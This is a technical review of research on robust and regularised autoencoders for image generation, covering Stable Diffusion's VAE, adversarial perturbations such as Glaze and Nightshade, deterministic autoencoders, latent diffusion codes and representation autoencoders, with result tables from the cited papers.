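Fragile encoders now matter outside research because image generators such as Stable Diffusion use a VAE to compress images before a diffusion model processes them. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025) identifies the encoder as the more vulnerable part of such systems. In its small-scale experiments, attacks were much less effective without access to the encoder's gradients.

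Some artists and photographers rely on this weakness when they add small changes to their pictures to stop others from using a generator to edit or imitate them. *CAT* (2025) finds that these changes work because they distort the picture's code. It also shows how to undo the protection by training the autoencoder to reconstruct the protected pictures accurately.

In *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) made Stable Diffusion's encoder more robust in general. For each training image, they searched for the change that most damaged the reconstruction, altering no pixel's brightness by more than 8 steps out of 255. They then trained the encoder so that the decoder recovered the clean image from the altered one. The denoising autoencoder of 2008 was trained similarly, but with random damage instead of worst-case damage. A second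 penalty kept the codes of clean images close to their old values so that the diffusion model could still use them.

The extra training took only 5,000 steps and left the decoder unchanged. Reconstructions of clean images mostly improved. On ImageNet, pixel accuracy improved by the equivalent of about 20 per cent less squared error, and the FID fell from 3.71 to 3.09. A measure of perceived difference worsened slightly, from 0.15 to 0.16. Some of the gain in pixel accuracy may come from the additional training itself, since its loss directly favours pixel accuracy. Even so, the result suggests that a model can be made robust with less loss of quality than a larger $\beta$ causes, because a larger $\beta$ penalises information in the code whether or not an attacker could exploit it.

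Lee and colleagues report that the new encoder resists Nightshade, which alters training images so that a generator learns to confuse one concept with another. It also resists PhotoGuard, Mist and Glaze, which people use to protect their pictures. The repair that makes the generator more reliable therefore weakens the protection these tools give.

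## Regularised autoencoders without random codes

When Lu and Chen tampered with codes directly, deterministic autoencoders held up slightly better than VAEs, so a stable decoder may not need random codes. In *From Variational to Deterministic Autoencoders* (2019), Ghosh, Sajjadi and colleagues had already asked whether image generation needs them. They replaced the noise in the codes with an explicit penalty and got images at least as good as a VAE's.

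### Replacing the noise with a penalty

Ghosh and colleagues describe the VAE as a deterministic autoencoder with noise in the decoder's input, which smooths the decoder. If every code has the same fixed spread, the KL term reduces to a penalty on the squared size of the codes. Taking away the noise and penalising a steep decoder directly gives the loss

$$\lVert x - g(z)\rVert^2 + \frac{\beta}{2}\lVert z\rVert^2 + \lambda R(g), \qquad z = f(x),$$

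where $R$ measures how steep the decoder is, and $\beta$ and $\lambda$ are constants.

Ghosh and colleagues tried two versions of $R$: weight decay on the decoder, and the squared size of the decoder's Jacobian at the training codes, which they call a gradient penalty. They also tried spectral normalisation, which divides each layer's weights by the largest factor by which the layer can stretch an input.

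The middle term is needed because the scale of the codes is otherwise arbitrary. Suppose the data have a variance of 1, the encoder multiplies each input by $c$, and the decoder divides by $c$. Every reconstruction is perfect, and the gradient penalty is $\lambda/c^2$. Without the middle term, training could shrink the gradient penalty towards zero by enlarging the codes. With $\beta = 0.02$ and $\lambda = 0.01$, the two penalties add up to $0.01c^2 + 0.01/c^2$, which is smallest at $c = 1$.

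The gradient penalty measures steepness only at the training codes, so it has the same gap as the contractive autoencoder's penalty. Spectral normalisation also constrains the decoder between those codes, but the networks in these experiments contained batch normalisation, which rescales the signals from layer to layer, so the decoder as a whole could still be steep. The loss also does not directly limit how far a small change to an image can move its code.

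### Fitting a density to the finished codes

Without a prior, there is no obvious distribution from which to draw new codes. After training, Ghosh and colleagues encode the training images and fit a density to the resulting codes. To generate an image, they draw a code from this density and decode it. The density has to be fairly simple, because one with a narrow spike at every training code would only produce reconstructions of the training images.

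They compared a single bell curve with a mixture of ten, using the same network design for every model. The table gives the FID of the generated images, where lower is better. For the ordinary VAE, the single curve is its standard normal prior.

| Model | MNIST, one curve | MNIST, ten | CIFAR-10, one curve | CIFAR-10, ten | Faces, one curve | Faces, ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 19.21 | 17.66 | 106.37 | 103.78 | 48.12 | 45.52 |
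| VAE, equal spreads | 33.79 | 17.87 | 94.75 | 86.64 | 48.87 | 49.30 |
| Code-size penalty only | 23.92 | 9.81 | 83.87 | 76.28 | 48.20 | 44.68 |
| With weight decay | 22.22 | 8.69 | 80.80 | 74.16 | 51.13 | 47.97 |
| With gradient penalty | 22.21 | 11.54 | 83.05 | 76.33 | 116.30 | 45.63 |
| With spectral normalisation | 19.67 | 11.74 | 84.25 | 75.30 | 44.74 | 40.95 |
| Plain autoencoder | 58.73 | 10.66 | 84.74 | 76.47 | 127.85 | 45.10 |

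With the mixture, the best deterministic model beat the VAE on all three datasets. The most surprising result is in the last row, where a plain autoencoder with no penalties did much better than the VAE on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and about as well on faces when its codes came from a mixture of ten curves. With a single curve, its FID on faces was nearly three times as high. Much of the plain autoencoder's apparent defect therefore came from a poor choice of codes to decode.

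The penalties still helped on faces, where spectral normalisation lowered the FID from 45.10 to 40.95. Ghosh and colleagues also decoded points midway between the codes of two faces. The FID for these midpoints was 50.94 with the plain autoencoder, 44.49 with the VAE and 39.53 with spectral normalisation. On CIFAR-10, however, the plain autoencoder's midpoints were better than those from the VAE or spectral normalisation, and no single penalty was best in every test.

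Fitting a mixture to the VAE's codes improved its images only a little, although Dutta and colleagues later got much larger gains with a more flexible density. Much of the VAE's trouble on CIFAR-10 was in the decoder. Even its reconstructions of real photographs had an FID of 57.94, compared with 30.52 for the plain autoencoder. Ghosh and colleagues describe fixing the decoder's variance at 1 as common practice, but a variance that large acts like a heavy KL weight, so a better-tuned VAE might close part of the gap.

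They also tested the design on molecules, which a VAE can encode so that chemists can search the latent space for useful compounds. In such a search, 72 per cent of the molecules from the deterministic model were valid, compared with 28 per cent for the standard VAE. But a VAE with equal spreads reached 76 per cent, so the noise did no harm in this case. The standard VAE's low score seems to have come from letting the encoder set the spread separately for each input.

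*Batch norm with entropic regularization turns deterministic autoencoders into generative models* (2020) keeps a simple prior without using random codes. Batch normalisation fixes the mean and variance of each number in the code, and an extra term in the loss rewards high entropy, which means codes that are spread out and unpredictable. This pushes the codes towards a normal distribution, because it has the highest entropy for a given variance. At a variance of 1, its entropy is 1.42 nats, compared with 1.24 for an even spread over an interval. The match is not always perfect, and fitting a mixture afterwards still improves the images.

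### Training on altered images

A decoder penalty does not stop an attacker from exploiting the encoder. *Trading off Image Quality for Robustness is not Necessary* (Saseendran, Skubch and colleagues, 2022) added a defence to a deterministic autoencoder whose codes had to follow a preset mixture of bell curves. For each training image, the method searched for a small change, limited at every pixel, that moved the code as far as possible. The search takes a single gradient step, so it needs less computation than the repeated steps of some earlier defences.

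Saseendran and colleagues then required the altered images' codes to follow the same mixture as the clean ones. This alone does not tie each altered image to its original. If two images have the codes −1 and 1 and the alterations swap them, the distribution of codes is unchanged, but each altered image decodes to the other image. They therefore added a term that makes each altered code correlate with its clean partner. At full strength, the two codes would have to be equal, but Saseendran and colleagues warn that too strong a link can spoil the images.

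The model was tested by searching for the change of a given size that most damaged the output, then comparing that output with the reconstruction of the unaltered image. A similarity of 1 means the two are identical. The table shows MNIST results for changes of length up to 3, along with the FID of generated digits.

| Model | Similarity under attack | FID |
|---|---|---|
| VAE | 0.27 | 43.21 |
| Deterministic, mixture only | 0.37 | 38.89 |
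| Altered images added | 0.56 | 40.16 |
| Altered codes linked to clean ones | 0.82 | 39.37 |

The deterministic design brought most of the improvement in image quality but only a little of the robustness, which came mainly from training on altered images and linking the codes. That training slightly worsened the FID, raising it by about half a point. The full model's FID was still lower than a VAE's, at 38.89 versus 58.98 on house numbers and 51.98 versus 69.48 on faces.

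The codes also stayed more useful under attack. When an attacker altered images of house numbers, the accuracy of a classifier trained on a VAE's codes fell from 62 to 26 per cent, while that of a classifier trained on the new model's codes fell from 71 to 59 per cent. A few other models did slightly better in single tests, such as one attack on clothing images, but none did so consistently.

This is weaker evidence against random codes than the word "deterministic" implies. The encoder gives one code per image, but Saseendran and colleagues add standard normal noise to that code during training, much as a VAE with equal spreads does. They also caution that later attacks may succeed where the tested ones failed, and GRILL, the attack designed to get past vanishing gradients, came out three years later.

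### The nearly deterministic codes of image generators

Latent diffusion models also fit a density after training the autoencoder, but on a much larger scale. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) first train an autoencoder to compress images, then train a diffusion model to generate its codes. The diffusion model replaces the ten-curve mixture and can represent far more complicated distributions. Stable Diffusion's autoencoder compresses a 256 by 256 colour image from 196,608 numbers to 4,096.

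Engineers usually call this autoencoder a VAE, but its KL weight is only about $10^{-6}$. Rombach and colleagues added this "slight KL-penalty" to stop the codes from varying over an arbitrarily wide range. They wanted accurate reconstructions and did not need the codes to match a simple prior, because the diffusion model would learn their distribution.

Such a small weight means that training barely penalises precise codes. A code number with a centre of 0 and a spread of 0.0001 has a KL penalty of about 8.7 nats, which the weight reduces to 0.0000087. Even an extreme centre adds little to the loss. *Exploring Representation-Aligned Latent Space for Better Generation* (2025) reports that the codes of Stable Diffusion's autoencoder range from about −66 to 68, whereas a standard normal distribution almost never produces a number beyond 6.

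Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Sampling Perturbations with Variance Expansion Loss for Latent Diffusion Models*, explain the small spread much as Kumar and Poole did: a steep decoder favours precise codes, and only the KL term pushes back. If $T$ is the sum of the squared entries of the decoder's Jacobian, the two balance at a code variance of about

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{\beta}{2T+\beta}.$$

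With $T = 50$ and $\beta = 10^{-6}$, the variance is $10^{-8}$. Li and colleagues measured a variance of the same size at this weight, and they conclude that it makes almost no difference whether the diffusion model trains on the random codes or on their centres. The textbook *Generative Models* (2026) notes that in the limit where the encoder and decoder variances are both zero, a VAE is a standard autoencoder.

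### Codes that a diffusion model gets slightly wrong

Nearly exact codes can make the decoder fragile again. The diffusion model never generates a perfect code, and a decoder trained with almost no noise may handle small errors badly. Li and colleagues demonstrated this with two-dimensional data. An autoencoder with a tiny KL weight squeezed its codes into a thin strip. It reconstructed the data better than a version with more noise, and the diffusion model trained on its codes had a lower loss. But the generated points were visibly worse, because slight errors pushed codes off the strip.

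Their remedy drops the KL term and adds a penalty of about $\lambda/\sigma^2$, which grows quickly as the spread shrinks. A separate penalty keeps the codes from becoming too large. The balance is now at $\sigma^2 = \sqrt{\lambda/T}$. With their $\lambda = 0.1$ and the same $T = 50$, this gives a variance of about 0.045, close to the 0.06 they measured. On ImageNet, the FID of generated images fell from 23.12 to 18.90, while the FID of reconstructions rose from 0.39 to 0.46.

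The amount of noise cannot be the whole explanation. A KL weight of 1 produced a similar variance, 0.07, but the FID of generated images stayed at 23.18. Li and colleagues say their loss adapts the noise to the decoder's sensitivity, but the KL term does that too, as Kumar and Poole's formula for the best spread shows. The more important difference may be that the KL term also pulls the centres of the codes towards zero.

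Li and colleagues found that changing the KL weight from $10^{-6}$ to 2 hardly affected generation, but Zhang, Chu and colleagues (2026) found a strong effect in *SpeeDiff*. They train the autoencoder and the diffusion model together, so the encoder can learn codes that are easier to generate. The table shows how the KL weight affected their largest model. The typical variance comes from the average log variance.

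| KL weight | Typical code variance | FID, generated | FID, reconstructed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | practically zero | 3.91 | 0.34 |
| 0.000001 | 0.000002 | 2.48 | 0.39 |
| 0.000003 | 0.0001 | 1.94 | 0.44 |
| 0.00001 | 0.001 | 1.69 | 0.59 |
| 0.00003 | 0.013 | 1.86 | 0.87 |
| 0.0001 | 0.12 | 2.76 | 1.46 |

A weight of zero gives a plain autoencoder, which had the best reconstructions and the worst generated images. The best generator had a typical spread of only about 0.03, so a little noise helped but more did harm. Joint training may explain why the weight mattered so much here. It lets the encoder trivialise the diffusion model's task by giving all images nearly the same code, which raised the FID to 33.95 in an early version. Zhang and colleagues prevent this mainly by decoding the diffusion model's cleaned-up codes and comparing the results with the original images, which also trains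 the decoder on slightly wrong codes.

*Unified Latents (UL)* (2026) returns to equal spreads. The encoder outputs a single code, and the program adds noise with a fixed standard deviation of about 0.08, chosen to match the finest precision of the diffusion model that generates the codes. The paper reports that letting the encoder learn its own distribution made training unstable.

### Representation autoencoders

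A more radical change is to stop training the encoder for reconstruction. In *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2025) take an encoder that has already learned to recognise what is in images, freeze it, and train only a decoder to turn its features back into pixels. By default they use DINOv2, which was trained on unlabelled images. This design and that of Ghosh and colleagues are both abbreviated RAE, but they have little else in common.

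A representation autoencoder has no KL term and no bottleneck. For an image of 256 by 256 pixels, the code is 256 lists of 768 numbers, or 196,608 numbers in all, as many as in the image itself. A plain autoencoder with a code that long could learn to copy its input, but here the encoder's weights are frozen, so it can't adapt to make copying easy. A simple classifier using only the codes identified the subject of ImageNet photographs 84.5 per cent of the time, compared with about 8 per cent for codes from Stable Diffusion's autoencoder. Reconstructions were also slightly better, with an FID of 0.49 against 0.62.

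Because the encoder gives one exact code per image, the decoder would normally train only on isolated points. Zheng and colleagues therefore add noise to the codes while training the decoder, varying its strength at random. This improved the FID of generated images from 4.81 to 4.28 but worsened that of reconstructions from 0.49 to 0.57. The noise only prepares the decoder for the diffusion model's mistakes and carries no information about the image.

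Other changes had larger effects. Adjusting the diffusion model's noise levels to suit the long codes had already cut the FID from 23.08 to 4.81, and a wider network later cut it to 2.16. With longer training, the final model reached 1.51 without guidance, an extra step that steers generation. Zhang and colleagues reached 1.50 with a VAE. Autoencoders can therefore reach this level of image quality with or without random codes.

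Tong, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders*, applied the design to generating images from written descriptions. They compared a frozen SigLIP-2, an encoder trained on images paired with text, with the VAE from FLUX, a leading image generator. The diffusion model learned four times as fast with the frozen encoder as with the VAE, as measured by one test of how well images match their descriptions, and 4.6 times as fast by another. When they continued training on a smaller set of high-quality images, the models that used the VAE overfitted badly after 64 epochs, while those that used the frozen encoder were still stable at 256.

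The FLUX VAE remained better at reconstruction, with an FID of 0.288 against 0.435 on ImageNet and 0.638 against 1.621 on images of text. A frozen encoder that learned to recognise objects can discard details such as the exact shape of a letter. *Improved Baselines with Representation Autoencoders* (2026) reduces this loss of detail by using features from all the encoder's layers instead of only the last. It also trains the diffusion model's internal features to match those of the same encoder, which improves generation.

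Tong and colleagues dropped the decoder noise. The noise clearly helped during roughly the first 15,000 training steps of the diffusion model, but its benefit was negligible by 120,000 steps. As the diffusion model improves, its codes presumably contain fewer errors for the decoder to tolerate. This is good evidence that a strong generator can do without the noise, but a strong generator does not make the decoder safe with codes from other sources, such as an altered image or a tampered file.

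### Smooth codes without calibrated uncertainty

Penalties, fixed noise or a frozen encoder can all provide a latent space that works well for generating images, but unlike the VAE, they do not also provide a measure of how far to trust a particular reconstruction.

Ghosh and colleagues train the decoder on squared error, which implies the same uncertainty for every image, as in a plain autoencoder. The density fitted to the codes can catch some unfamiliar inputs that the reconstruction error misses, and the reconstruction error can catch some that the density misses. A VAE adds the two measures in nats, and the decoder's variance sets their relative weight. Without that variance, a user has to choose the weighting. Ghosh and colleagues selected their models for image quality and did not test calibration.

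The remaining noise is no substitute for a measure of uncertainty about each image. In *Unified Latents*, it is the same for a sharp photograph and an unreadable one. In Li and colleagues' design, it varies between images, but it depends on the decoder's steepness and a constant, $\lambda$, that the engineer picks. With the same decoder and images, multiplying $\lambda$ by four doubles the variance of every code.

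A diffusion model trained on the codes contains a detailed density, and the codes of a representation autoencoder may suit such a model well. Ding and colleagues used nearly the same arrangement to detect unfamiliar images. But the resulting score, like the reconstruction error, only ranks images and is not a calibrated probability of error.

Uncertainty estimates can improve without random codes, because uncertainty can also come from the weights. In Miani and colleagues' test on half-hidden digits, an ensemble of ordinary autoencoders was better calibrated than the VAE. An engineer could train several regularised decoders on the same codes and measure how much their outputs differ. This measure would still not account for information the shared encoder had discarded, because every decoder would receive the same incomplete code.
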